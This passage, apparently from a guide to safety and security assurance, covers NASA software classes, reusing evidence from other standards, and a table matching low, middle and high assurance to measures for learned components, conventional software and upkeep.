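Even within NASA, the same letter has different meanings. The flight software on a Class A payload is "Software Class B", because Software Class A is for human space flight. Payloads in Classes B and C also have Software Class B, so raising a mission from Class C to Class A would not change the class of its flight software.

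Buyers can still reuse evidence from another scheme if they match it to each of their own requirements. The supplier's code reviews and tests may well count towards index 1 if they cover the same version, hazards and operating conditions. The buyer would then pay only for the missing evidence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) takes a similar approach with the car industry's safety standard, partly because the military standard gives little detail on specific measures for each level of risk.

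### Low, middle and high assurance

The table groups the main choices roughly and does not match them to any scheme's levels. A programme should choose a column for each property of each part. For example, the season mission's maintenance assistant needs low assurance for safety but high assurance for security.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to choose it** | People can easily notice and reverse errors, and attackers have little to gain | Errors could cause injuries or large losses but someone can usually step in, or criminals may attack | One failure could kill people, or a capable state may attack |
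| **Learned component** | Tests on realistic cases, a fixed version and few permissions | Checks on the training data, tests across all operating conditions, adversarial tests and a monitor | Independent, highly assured monitors or barriers that limit the harm from any output; if none will work, a different design |
| **Conventional software** | Code review, automatic analysis and a memory-safe language for new code | Traced requirements, measured test coverage, independent review and proof that run-time errors cannot occur | Full analysis down to the code, proof of the most critical parts, strict separation and expert attackers |
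| **Upkeep** | Spot checks and an easy way to restore the last version | Repeated tests after each model change, checks for drift and agreed triggers for withdrawal | Few changes to monitors, new evidence before each release that affects the old evidence, and independent reassessment |
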